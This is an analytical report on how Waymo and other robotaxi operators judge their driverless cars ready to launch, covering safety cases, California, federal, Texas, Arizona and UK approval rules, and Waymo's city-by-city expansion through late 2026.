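The twelve criteria form the main branches of Waymo's safety case. The case supports the general claim that Waymo's method of assessing its cars is sound, and the readiness review applies that method to each new release. If the method fails to detect some kind of risk, that risk may go unnoticed in every release.

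UL 4600 is a standard for the safety cases of automated vehicles, produced by the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories and the company Edge Case Research. It calls for explicit goals and for arguments, backed by evidence, that the vehicle meets them, but it doesn't prescribe a technology or design process. Older car-industry standards are narrower. ISO 26262 deals with electrical and electronic faults, and ISO 21448 deals with systems that work as designed but still behave dangerously, like Uber's software in Tempe. UL 4600 covers the whole argument, though a company still has to justify how much risk it considers acceptable. California now requires a safety case as well.

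### How safe is safe enough?

Engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but there is dispute over how much risk is unreasonable. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, found one answer in United Nations and European Union rules. Those rules treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a competent and careful human driver.

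In some of its simulated emergencies, Waymo compares its cars with an attentive, sober driver. This is a stricter test than a comparison with drivers in general, some of whom are drunk or exhausted. Waymo's crash-rate benchmark comes from data on human crashes, so a car could pass one comparison and fail the other.

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), RAND argued against waiting until automated cars are nearly perfect, because the delay could lead to hundreds of thousands of deaths over many years in crashes that merely good cars would have avoided. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year on certain roads and automated cars would kill 90. Waiting ten years for a much better car would result in 100 additional deaths. If the cars also improve through experience on the road, launching early brings the better version sooner.

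The weak point in RAND's argument is its assumption that the first cars would kill 90 people and not 110. No company can drive enough test miles before launch to know whether that is true. The argument is a good reason not to demand perfection, but a company can't use it to decide whether its car is ready.

Philip Koopman, an engineer who led the writing of UL 4600, and William Widen, a law professor, object to judging safety by net harm alone. They argue that a lower average doesn't excuse negligent driving, just as a human driver who runs a red light and kills someone can't escape blame by pointing to 20 years without a crash. A lower total can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. Total deaths could fall from 100 to 90, for example, while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 30.

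Nolte and colleagues agree that safety involves more than physical harm, but they think existing general definitions of risk are broad enough to cover this. They also warn against treating safety as the absence of risk, since a car cautious enough to eliminate all risk would be useless as transport.

Waymo accepts much of Koopman and Widen's point. Favarò and colleagues argue that a company doesn't have to choose between good totals and good behaviour in individual situations, and their criteria include both traffic law and vulnerable road users. A Waymo analysis of driverless miles up to June 2026 looked separately at pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and found fewer injury crashes for each group than with human drivers. This is good evidence that the cars haven't made the streets more dangerous for those groups. But if a car illegally passes a school bus and misses the children,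 the crash rate stays the same. A competent and careful driver would have stopped, so a company needs a separate test for this kind of behaviour even if its averages are good.

### Who checks Waymo's work?

Waymo writes the criteria, sets the targets, gathers the evidence and decides whether its cars have passed. The executives who decide include product leaders, who presumably want to launch. Waymo doesn't publish the targets, so outsiders can't check whether they were demanding or whether the cars met them. When its cars kept driving into freeway construction zones in 2026, nobody outside the company could tell whether its tests had missed the problem or its board had known about it and accepted the risk.

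Favarò and colleagues reply that industry and regulators should agree on minimum targets, but only after settling what to measure. They also say that the people who write the safety case are independent of those who run the tests, and that another internal reviewer checks their work for bias. These checks should catch some honest mistakes, but everyone involved works for Waymo.

Waymo hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, to provide an outside view. TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's programme for working with police and firefighters in 2024, as Waymo (2024) announced, and audited its safety-case and remote assistance programmes in 2025. According to Waymo (2025), the auditors read its policies, interviewed employees and spent several days watching remote assistance at work. They concluded that both programmes followed industry guidelines and that the safety-case programme also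 met an international standard, ISO 15026-2.

These audits are somewhat useful because a company can have excellent written procedures that nobody follows. But they covered how Waymo builds and manages its safety case, and Waymo's announcement doesn't mention any check of the targets or of any particular decision to launch. The guidelines that the auditors applied came from an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. Aurora (2026), a driverless-truck company, told Senator Markey that it had led the group's work on defining remote assistance. The remote assistance audit also didn't prevent the mistake with the school bus.

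Federal regulators can investigate on their own initiative, though they usually do so after something has gone wrong. Waymo issued a software recall in 2025 because its cars were passing stopped school buses. In November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which oversees vehicle recalls, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked (Chen, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, 2026). The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

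## What regulators require before each step

In California, a company that has approved its own launch still needs permission from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to drive on public roads and from the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to carry passengers. Arizona and Texas require much less, and the federal government doesn't approve launches.

### California's two sets of permits

The DMV issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for driverless testing and a third for deployment. Companies must renew the testing permits every two years. A deployment permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up.

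The CPUC regulates robotaxi companies as charter-party carriers, a category that also covers limousine firms. It set up two pilot programmes without fares in 2018, and its *Decision Authorizing Deployment of Drivered and Driverless Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service* (2020) added two in which companies can charge fares. Each programme requires a particular DMV permit (CPUC, 2022).

| CPUC programme | Safety driver in the car? | Fares? | Shared rides between strangers? | DMV permit needed |
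|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivered Pilot | Yes | No | No | Testing with a driver |
| Driverless Pilot | No | No | No | Driverless testing |
| Drivered Deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deployment |
| Driverless Deployment | No | Yes | Depends on the company's safety plan | Deployment |

A company can be further along with one agency than with the other. In May 2026, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, Nuro was one of five companies with both a DMV permit for driverless testing and a place in the CPUC's Drivered Pilot. Nuro could test empty cars without a safety driver, but the Drivered Pilot required one whenever a car carried passengers.

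Before joining either pilot, a company must have run its cars for at least 30 days under the matching DMV permit. Both driverless programmes also require a passenger safety plan in which the company explains how riders will find the right car and reach staff during a trip, what happens if someone hostile approaches, and how all this will work for disabled riders. The CPUC leaves driving safety to the DMV.

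The CPUC's commissioners vote on a company's first application for paid driverless service, as they did for Waymo in August 2023. Later changes go to the CPUC's staff, who check only whether the revised safety plan meets the existing rules. This review can still take months. For its latest expansion, Waymo sent the CPUC its plan more than two months after the DMV had approved the larger territory. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that in May the staff asked how Waymo keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars and protects riders during major disruptions. The staff approved the plan on August 14, nearly nine months after the DMV's decision. For Waymo's previous expansion, in 2025, the CPUC's approval came about two months after the DMV's.

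A service that California doesn't count as automated avoids most of these requirements. Tesla carries riders there under an ordinary charter permit, according to *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*, from the trade newsletter Road to Autonomy. A CPUC official said in March that Tesla was not running an autonomous vehicle service in the state. Tesla therefore doesn't have to file the quarterly reports that Waymo does.

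### What a company must show the DMV

The California DMV's rules, adopted on April 28, 2026, require a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply for deployment. Each testing phase must cover at least 50,000 miles, so a company needs at least 100,000 test miles before its driverless cars can serve the public. For heavy trucks, the minimum is 500,000 miles per phase. By the rule of three, 50,000 incident-free miles can show only that a car isn't very dangerous, so the other requirements matter more.

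California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the deployment rules, lists what an application for a driverless service must contain. Besides the total test mileage, the company has to supply:

- its crash reports to federal regulators from the past year
- a record of hard braking in the past 12 months
- a record of immobilisations, when a driverless car got stuck and needed somebody to intervene, over the same period
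- a description of its safety case.

The rules set no pass mark for any of these. A car may brake hard because a child ran into the road or because it mistook a plastic bag for something solid, so a simple limit on hard stops could penalize good driving. But without any limits, a company can't know in advance what record would lead to a refusal.

The safety case must cover five subjects: equipment faults, dangerous behaviour by equipment that works as designed, the risks of machine learning, cybersecurity, and how the company runs its service. An early draft of the rules could have been read as requiring a finished document that complied with set standards. After companies objected, the California DMV dropped the words "completed" and "compliance with". Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single standard covers automated driving and that companies keep revising their safety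 cases as the system changes.

Officials also decided to ask for a description of the evidence rather than all of it, which can be long and highly technical. They may request more and consult outside experts. Still, someone who reads a summary is more likely to notice a missing argument than a badly built simulation. The company signs its submission under penalty of perjury, and the DMV can suspend its permit immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information. These penalties discourage lying, but they don't prevent a company from being sincerely overconfident.

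The DMV must approve a complete application if officials are satisfied that the system "does not pose an unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules don't define unreasonable risk, so officials could compare the car with an average driver or with a careful one. California DMV's *Express Terms*, a January 2026 draft, defines an "imminent hazard" more precisely, as a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while officials investigate.

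An undefined standard lets the DMV expect more as the technology improves without rewriting its rules. But it also means that neither the company nor the public can check a decision against a stated level of risk.

The old rules were looser and set no minimum mileage. Companies submitted a summary of their testing that gave the total miles, the methods and the more serious collisions. A company had to give the DMV a safety assessment only if it had already published one. Officials asked whether the cars were "safe to operate on public roads", a test no better defined than the new one, though it sounds stricter. The 2026 rules also ended the annual disengagement reports and lifted a ban on automated vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds or more.

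### Which changes need a new approval

A company with a deployment permit must get it amended before it does any of the following, listed in section 228.12(b) of the rules:

1. changes the SAE level at which the car operates
2. adds a type of road
3. raises the car's maximum speed by more than 15 mph above the approved one
4. adds a geographic area
5. removes a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog
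6. adds a make or model of vehicle
7. changes the approved days or hours.

For each application, the company has to drive at least 25,000 more test miles throughout the intended operational design domain and update its safety case. It can do all of this driving with safety drivers and support the safety case with simulation. So the state requires driverless test miles before a company's first driverless launch, but not before it extends that service to freeways.

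Read literally, the requirement is also the same 25,000 miles whether a company wants to operate two hours later or add freeways, which is odd because adding freeways is riskier. The updated safety case can reflect that difference, and officials can ask for more evidence about the riskier change.

Two important changes are missing from the list. A company can increase its fleet from 100 cars to 1,000 without an amended permit, although people on the street will encounter its cars far more often. It can also update its driving software, even though the miles it drove to qualify for the permit are weaker evidence about the new version. Requiring a new application for every update would be unworkable and could delay urgent fixes. Without that requirement, the DMV depends on the company's own readiness reviews and on reports after launch to catch an update that makes the car worse.

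Waymo hasn't had to meet the 25,000-mile requirement for its current territory, because the DMV approved it five months before the new rules.

### Restrictions in place of suspension

Under the old deployment rules, the DMV's formal penalties were suspending or revoking a permit. It can now impose narrower limits, for example by cutting the number of cars in an area, closing off certain places or types of road, lowering speeds, shortening hours or banning operation in bad weather. It can also order the company to put a person back in the car, which returns the service to an earlier step.

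The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before imposing a restriction, but it can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. The company may then request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company submits data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

The power to restrict only part of a service should make it easier for officials to act early. If an agency's only option is to shut down the whole service, it may wait too long to take such a drastic step over one situation that the cars handle badly. But a partial restriction makes sense only if the danger is confined to the restricted conditions. When the DMV took Waymo off California's freeways in November 2026 and left it on city streets, it had to judge that the cars' trouble with construction zones was tolerable at lower speeds.

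If the DMV suspends or revokes a permit, the CPUC's permission lapses automatically. The rules for restoring that permission are less clear, because the CPUC's 2018 decision required the CPUC to judge whether service could safely resume, while its 2020 decision mentioned only the DMV's approval. Commissioner Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (September 2026) proposes that CPUC staff restore permission once the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The proposal has no legal force unless the CPUC adopts it.

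### The federal role

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) doesn't approve cars before launch. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover crash protection and equipment such as brakes and lights. No federal standard tests how well an automated system drives. NHTSA gets involved before launch if a company needs an exemption from the equipment standards. It granted one for Zoox's purpose-built vehicle in July 2026, but, as Road to Autonomy points out, the exemption didn't allow Zoox to charge for rides in California.

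NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires companies to report crashes in which an automated driving system was on at the time or shortly before. The June 2025 version gives them five days, up from one in the first version, to report serious crashes, such as those in which someone dies, goes to hospital or is hit while walking or cycling. Companies must report less serious crashes monthly if the property damage exceeds $1,000.

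NHTSA's June 2025 order requires companies to report crashes, but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. California requires companies to report their miles on its roads every quarter. Its rules also adopt the federal order by name and keep the same reporting duties in place if NHTSA withdraws it.

After launch, NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and, if necessary, order a recall. A robotaxi recall is usually a software update that the company sends to its own cars. In California, the DMV may also immediately suspend any car with an open recall of its automated driving system.

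### Arizona, Texas and Britain

Arizona mostly requires written assurances. Under a 2021 law, which built on a 2018 governor's order, a company tells the state that its driverless cars meet federal standards, can obey traffic law and will reach a minimal risk condition if the system fails. It also gives the police a plan for dealing with the cars. It doesn't have to submit a safety case or complete a set number of test miles. The state can still step in afterwards, as the governor did when he suspended Uber's testing after the crash in Tempe. But Waymo itself decided to take its cars off the Phoenix freeways in November 2026.

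Texas's rules have recently become a little more like California's. Since May 2026, Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, has required commercial operators of driverless vehicles to get state authorisation. Companies certify much the same things as in Arizona, including that the car records data and can stop safely if its system fails. The main change is that the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles can now restrict, suspend or cancel the authorisation of a company whose cars endanger the public. Texas sets no minimum mileage, and cities can't add their own rules.

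Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines its safety goal more fully than California's rules do. It requires safety principles that aim to make automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the government will authorise vehicles using a test based on those principles. In late 2026 the government was still preparing most of this system and planned to introduce it fully in the second half of 2027. It brought forward a separate permit scheme for passenger services to 2026 so that pilots could start earlier. A service that resembles a taxi needs consent from the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

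### The case against mileage minimums

The industry's main objection to mileage minimums is that they measure only distance, not what happened along the way. California requires testing throughout the intended domain, so a company can't do all of it on one easy road. But the rules don't specify how to divide the miles, and 50,000 miles may include very few of the situations that kill people. Engineers can stage those situations on a closed course or run thousands of variations in simulation, but neither adds to the mileage total.

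California's rules also give car companies no credit for test miles driven in other states. For trucks, up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles required in each phase before a company's first deployment can come from other states. A car company with millions of good driverless miles in Phoenix would have to start from zero in California. Local roads differ, but that record is surely better evidence of safety than a newcomer's first 50,000 miles.

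Waymo made a similar argument against repeating the CPUC's 30-day requirement whenever a company expands. It said the requirement was meant to give new fleets some experience on the road, which an operating company already has. Los Angeles's transport department wanted to repeat it for certain changes, such as adding freeways. Baker sided with Waymo. Two months later, the city's position looked stronger because the DMV had taken Waymo's experienced fleet off the freeways, though nobody knows whether another 30 days would have exposed the problem.

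The objections are stronger against relying on a mileage minimum than against having one. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish 50,000 miles in 50 days, so the burden is small. A serious company would need much more testing than that, so the minimum mainly keeps out companies that have barely tested. It becomes harmful only if officials or the public treat it as proof that a car is ready.

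### The cities' complaint

California's cities can't refuse a robotaxi service. When Waymo applied to expand, San Diego's public transport agency protested that stalled cars could block its buses and trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power cut of December 2025. It also worried about harm to the taxi trade and argued that cities and counties should decide whether to allow such services.

CPUC staff replied that they could consider only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the existing rules, and they did not rule on whether the objections were true. They said that the DMV was responsible for questions about safe driving, and that local control was a matter for the commission's general rule-making. This division is legally clear, but it means that no one has to weigh a city's objections to a particular launch at any point in the approval process.

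Waymo replied to the cities that the CPUC had already refused in 2020 to give them a veto, because it would create a patchwork of local rules. That concern is reasonable, since one taxi ride can cross several city boundaries, but it is a weaker argument against giving cities a formal say in narrower matters, such as where cars stop or how they behave around trolley tracks.

The dispute has continued since the approval. In September 2026, the San Diego City Council unanimously urged the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate (Voice of San Diego, *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo*, 2026). Local transport officials repeated the demand in November after the freeway ban and an incident at a San Diego trolley station (Murga, *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues*, 2026).

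Cities do have some influence once the cars arrive. Before deployment, a company must tell local authorities which roads it will use, what hours it will operate and when it will start. During an emergency, local officials can declare an area off limits, and the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Since July 2026, companies have also had to answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Police officers can report a car's traffic violations to the company, which must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The state will also penalise companies whose cars block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*).

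A robotaxi company can't carry passengers to or from a California airport without the airport's consent, even if both state agencies have approved the service. Cities want the same power but don't have it.

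## How Waymo widened its service

Waymo took nearly three years to go from its first driverless cars in Phoenix to a driverless service open to the public there, but about three months to do the same in San Diego and Tampa in 2026. As it expanded, it mostly changed one thing at a time: who could ride, the city, the type of road or the vehicle.

### Phoenix, 2017 to 2020

In 2017, Waymo began carrying local people who had applied to take part around Phoenix in Chrysler minivans with safety drivers. That November, the company announced that some of its minivans were driving on public streets in the suburb of Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat, though at first an employee sat in the back.

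A paid service followed in December 2018, again with safety drivers, and a few invited riders started taking driverless trips in late 2019. Driverless trips were still rare in early 2020, more than two years after the announcement in Chandler. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Waymo was then providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which 5 to 10% were driverless. That works out to between 50 and 200 driverless rides a week.

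Waymo was in effect running a small taxi business alongside a much smaller driverless trial. The taxi business let Waymo learn how passengers get in, get out and change their minds, with a safety driver still able to step in. Waymo opened the driverless service to the public in October 2020.

### San Francisco and Los Angeles

San Francisco has hills, fog and far more pedestrians than Chandler. To operate there, Waymo needed permits from two state agencies, the DMV and the CPUC. Waymo's 2026 CPUC filing gives September 30, 2021 as the date of its DMV deployment permit. The CPUC admitted Waymo to its four programmes in July 2019, February 2022, November 2022 and August 2023.

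This time Waymo started with invited riders, in August 2021, with safety drivers in the cars. Employees began taking driverless rides in March 2022, and invited riders began taking them for free late that year. Waymo could charge for driverless rides from August 2023, almost two years after it got the deployment permit. It dropped the waiting list in June 2024.

Waymo began driverless driving in Los Angeles in early 2023. Members of the public could try it on temporary passes that October, and the service opened to everyone in November 2024. Shortly before the full opening, Fortune (2024) listed San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles as the three places where Waymo charged fares, with Austin and Atlanta to follow through a partnership with Uber.

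### From single cities to batches

In Austin and Atlanta, riders request a trip in the Uber app and may get a Waymo car. The service opened in Austin in March 2025 and in Atlanta in June.

Waymo then started launching service in groups of cities. It removed the safety drivers in Miami on November 18, 2025, and planned to do the same in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando over the following weeks (Wessling, 2025, *Waymo launching driverless robotaxis in 5 more cities*). Only employees could ride at first. Waymo began taking public riders in Miami in January 2026 and in the other four cities on a single day in February. Waymo's *Ready to Ride* (2026) described the February launch as the first time the company had opened several cities at once. Nashville joined them in the spring.

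Waymo expanded next to Las Vegas, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. Its cars went driverless in Las Vegas on July 8, 2026, and the other three cities were due to follow within weeks, according to *Waymo launches robotaxi service in Las Vegas* (Alvarez, 2026). Waymo took its first public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, and in Las Vegas on September 14.

In these announcements, "open to the public" can mean open for sign-ups or open to everyone. Electrek's *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities* reported in September that anyone could hail a ride, but Waymo's *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) asked people to sign up and wait for a notification. Waymo (2026) announced that San Diego and Tampa would open to everyone only from October 14. The table below, which covers 13 of the 15 cities, therefore gives both dates.

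| Place | Driverless driving began | First public riders | Open to everyone | Driverless to first riders | Driverless to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | November 2017 | Late 2019 | October 2020 | About 2 years | 35 months |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | Late 2022 | June 2024 | About 8 months | 27 months |
| Los Angeles | Early 2023 | October 2023 | November 2024 | About 8 months | About 20 months |
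| Austin | March 2024 | March 2025 | March 2025 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Miami | November 18, 2025 | January 2026 | April 15, 2026 | 2 months | 5 months |
| Orlando | Winter 2025–26 | February 2026 | April 15, 2026 | Up to 3 months | Up to 5 months |
| Dallas | Winter 2025–26 | February 2026 | August 4, 2026 | Up to 3 months | Up to 9 months |
| Houston | Winter 2025–26 | February 2026 | August 20, 2026 | Up to 3 months | Up to 9 months |
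| San Antonio | Winter 2025–26 | February 2026 | October 14, 2026 | Up to 3 months | Up to 11 months |
| San Diego and Tampa | Summer 2026 | Early September 2026 | October 14, 2026 | Under 2 months | About 3 months |
| Denver | Summer 2026 | Early September 2026 | Not by late October | Under 2 months | – |
| Las Vegas | July 8, 2026 | September 14, 2026 | Not by late October | 2 months | – |

The wait for the first public riders shrank from two years to about two months. Most of that drop had happened by the Miami launch, and the wait has barely changed since. The wait for everyone else varies much more from city to city. San Antonio's invitation stage lasted about eight months and Tampa's about six weeks, although both cities already had driverless cars on their streets. Waymo hasn't explained the difference. A likely reason is the number of cars available in each city, since dropping the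 waiting list would disappoint people if there were too few cars.

These intervals leave out the months of supervised driving that came first, so they understate how long Waymo prepared.

### The paperwork for San Diego

San Diego and Tampa opened on the same day, but San Diego needed two state approvals. The DMV approved Waymo's larger California territory on November 21, 2025. On January 28, 2026, Waymo sent the CPUC an advice letter, which is a formal request for approval from the commission's staff.

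The letter had three attachments: a description and map of the operational design domain, a record of the DMV's approval, and the revised passenger safety plan. Among other things, the plan explained how riders can move their pick-up point, sound the horn, report an urgent problem on a screen or get a replacement car if a trip is cut short.

Objectors had 20 days to protest. The letter would take effect once the staff approved it in writing, which they did on August 14, after 198 days. Aere (2026) reported in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* that this approval was the last permission Waymo needed.

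The filing changed the map but left the rest of the domain description as the DMV had approved it in March 2025, with the same road types, speeds, hours and weather. It also covered a new vehicle, the Ojai, in both the old territory and the new.

The two approvals may not have delayed the launch much, since Waymo did not open any earlier in Tampa or Denver. In July, Waymo was still preparing to remove the safety drivers in San Diego.

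### Freeways, airports and new vehicles

Waymo took far longer to open freeways to the public than to open new cities. Its employees began riding driverless on Phoenix freeways in January 2024, and the company opened freeway routes to the public 22 months later, in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Austin and Miami got freeway rides after that. On Miami's city streets, the step from employee rides to public rides had taken two months. Waymo (2026) announced in August that driverless freeway testing would start soon in Dallas and called it the last step before public rides.

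A slower pace makes sense on freeways because most freeway miles are uneventful, so a car has to drive a long way before it meets a lane closure or a crash scene. The freeway pause of November 2026 showed that even 22 months weren't enough to get construction zones right.

By October 2024, Waymo was picking people up at the kerb at Phoenix's Sky Harbor airport, according to CleanTechnica (2024). It added San Francisco's airport later. In Las Vegas, Waymo added the airport on October 21, 2026, five weeks after it began carrying public riders in the city. It limited airport trips to existing riders at first and used pick-up zones reserved for automated vehicles at two terminals. In San Antonio, Waymo began serving the airport on the same day that the city's waiting list ended.

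The Ojai, an electric van made by the Chinese company Zeekr, carries the sixth generation of Waymo's driving system. Selected members of the public began riding in it on May 28, 2026, in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. These rides were free (Quartz, 2026). By August 19, any rider in those cities could get one, according to Washenko's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026). About 300 were in service by then (AutoTechInsight, *Waymo opens Ojai robo-taxi to all riders in three US markets*, 2026).

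Waymo introduced the new van in the three cities it knew best, a sensible way to tell whether a problem comes from the vehicle or the place. But less than two weeks after the van's full release there, the company took it to new riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and so was using a fairly new vehicle in new places.

Waymo has also begun letting teenagers aged 13 to 17 ride alone if a parent or guardian links their account. They can do so in Phoenix and, since September 22, 2026, in Nashville. The car drives the same way for a teenager, but a 13-year-old may need more help than an adult if the car gets stuck.

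### What carries over to a new city

Most of what a car has learned about driving works anywhere. A cyclist in Tampa looks and moves much like one in Phoenix, and the car's brakes work the same way in both cities. In its 2026 filing, Waymo calls its technology "highly transferable to new environments". Waymo (2025) made the same argument about Las Vegas in November 2025, describing traffic there as similar to that in cities it already served.

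Waymo still tests its cars in every new area before it removes the safety driver, because some things differ from one city to the next.

Waymo's staff identify the local laws and driving habits before the cars start driving in a new place, then update the software. Written road rules are the simplest to deal with, because engineers can test for them once they know them. For example, California lets drivers turn right at a red light after stopping unless a sign forbids it, while New York City bans the turn unless a sign allows it. Habits, such as how long local drivers keep going after a light turns red, are harder.

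Waymo's California operating domain excludes widespread snow and ice. That limit matters little in San Diego, but it could rule out a whole season in Denver or Detroit. Stocktwits' *Waymo To Launch Robotaxi Services In San Diego, Las Vegas, Detroit* quotes the company on its winter tests in Detroit and in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, one of the snowiest parts of the country. Those tests are useful evidence for Denver, but Waymo took its first public riders there in September, so the launch couldn't show how the service copes with a local winter.

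Emergency crews also differ between places, for example in their vehicles, uniforms and procedures at a crash. Before a launch, Waymo meets local police and firefighters and teaches them how to deal with its cars. Other problems are the same in every city, so successful launches elsewhere give little reassurance about them. In November 2026, the company recalled its entire fleet because the cars did not always stay stopped when police used hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

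A made-up example shows how an excellent average can hide a local weakness. Suppose 99% of driving in a new city is familiar, and the other 1% involves something the car handles so badly that it is 20 times as likely to crash. Its overall crash rate would be:

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.19

That is only 19% above its usual rate. If the usual rate is far below that of human drivers, the car's average will still be well below theirs. The miles already driven are therefore good evidence that a new city won't be a disaster overall, but poor evidence about the unfamiliar 1%, so local testing should concentrate on that part.

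The employee-only stage also cannot measure the local injury rate. If 50 cars each drive 100 miles a day for 60 days, they cover 300,000 miles. By the rule of three, driving that far without an injury crash rules out only rates above 10 per million miles. Figures that Waymo published in September 2026 imply about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers in the five areas it studied, so that 10-per-million limit is about 2.6 times the human rate. Two months of driving can expose problems that happen every few days, such as a junction where the cars keep getting stuck.

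When Waymo opened Denver, San Diego and Tampa, it cited its low rate of serious crashes. The analysis it published later that month covered more than 270 million driverless miles, all in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and none in the ten cities that opened in 2026. The data ended in June 2026, a month after the Ojai's first public rides, so nearly all of the miles must have been in older vehicles. The launches relied on the assumption that the record would transfer. That is reasonable for ordinary city driving, but it needs checking as miles accumulate in each city.

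### Accumulated evidence or commercial pressure?

Waymo's growing experience is a good explanation for its faster launches. When it was about to open its Phoenix service to the public, it had only 74,000 driverless miles and had never run a driverless taxi service. It had to work out remote assistance, cleaning, towing and dealings with police as it went along. By the time it reached Miami, it had done all this in five other places and driven well over a thousand times as far.

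The launches also fit this explanation. Waymo still starts with safety drivers and then employees, even in cities it considers familiar. It moved fastest on city streets, where it had the most experience, and took almost two years over freeways, where it had little. If Waymo had just been in a hurry, it would probably have rushed the freeways too, since they make trips across a large city much quicker and more attractive to customers.

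But Waymo had strong financial reasons to hurry, including investors who expected growth. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 at a valuation of $126 billion and borrowed another $5 billion in October (Hong, 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). In the third quarter, the Alphabet division that contains Waymo and several smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million, compared with a loss of $1.43 billion a year earlier.

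The company also announced its plans early. In November 2025, it announced a summer launch for Las Vegas, long before it removed the safety drivers there. The next month, Waymo (2025) wrote that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. A public date puts pressure on the people who decide whether the cars are ready, because a delay would look like a failure.

Announcing a date doesn't prove that anyone lowered the standard to meet it. Waymo also fell short of some of its ambitions. In February it said the new money would help it expand into more than 20 additional cities in 2026, but by the end of October it had opened service in ten that year, including Miami in January. Either it accepted delays or its figure of 20 included cities where it had only started work.

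Both explanations are probably partly right. Experience explains why two months of employee rides might be enough in a city like Tampa, but money, rather than experience, explains why Waymo needed to open ten cities in ten months. The pace matters for safety even if each launch is sound, because a flaw that the whole fleet shares will reach more streets before anyone finds it.

An outsider could tell the two apart more easily if Waymo published its targets and the launches that its Safety Board had postponed. If a company sometimes misses an announced date because of a failed test, that is good evidence that test results affect when it launches.

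### The service in late 2026

By Waymo's count, adding Denver, San Diego and Tampa brought its service to 14 cities, and adding Las Vegas two weeks later brought it to 15. According to Hong, the company's map still showed 15 at the end of October, with another 15 American cities marked as "up next". The current 15 are Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta, Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Nashville, Denver, San Diego, Tampa and Las Vegas.

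In some of the planned cities, the law is a bigger obstacle than the driving. New York, Massachusetts and New Jersey require a person behind the wheel, according to Vital City's *Where's Waymo?*. Waymo tested eight cars with safety drivers in New York City, but its permits there expired on March 31, 2026.

All 15 cities Waymo currently serves are in the United States. It has announced plans for London, Tokyo, Munich, Singapore, Madrid and Toronto, where it hopes to carry its first riders in 2028. London was supposed to come first, in 2026. In September, the city's first robotaxi service, which uses cars from the British company Wayve, still had a human driver. Nobody had yet used Britain's new permit for driverless services (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*). London may also require more than California does. The London Assembly Transport Committee's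 *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) discusses congestion, accessibility and the taxi trade as well as road danger.

The November recall gives the best count of Waymo's fleet, 4,488 driverless vehicles. In late October, Fraga (2026) reported in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara* that Waymo had passed 300 million driverless miles.

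In its January filing, Waymo reported more than 450,000 paid driverless rides a week across four states. By September, it was providing about 357,000 a week in California alone, so the national figure was presumably well above January's. In early 2020, Waymo had provided at most 200 driverless rides a week in Phoenix.

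## Other ways of removing the driver: Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

Waymo keeps a safety driver behind the wheel until the car is ready to drive without one. Tesla instead began its Texas service with an employee in the passenger seat. Zoox built a vehicle with no driver's seat. Beijing's rules require operators to move the employee from seat to seat in stages before removing them from the car.

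### Tesla's passenger-seat monitors

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin on June 22, 2025, to a small group of invited riders who paid a flat fare of $4.20. The cars were ordinary Model Y SUVs. Nobody sat behind the wheel, but an employee called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat.

The monitor could use the touchscreen to make the car pull over or stop in its lane, and could deal with passengers and the police. They couldn't steer properly or reach the pedals. If a car drifts across the centre line, a safety driver can steer it back, while a monitor can only stop it in front of the oncoming traffic. A monitor is probably also slower to stop the car, because a safety driver can keep a foot near the brake. At 40 mph, the car travels another 29 feet if braking starts half a second later.

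Stopping is especially risky on a freeway. When Tesla added freeway trips in Austin in September 2025, it moved its safety monitors into the driver's seat for those trips, which suggests that it recognized this risk.

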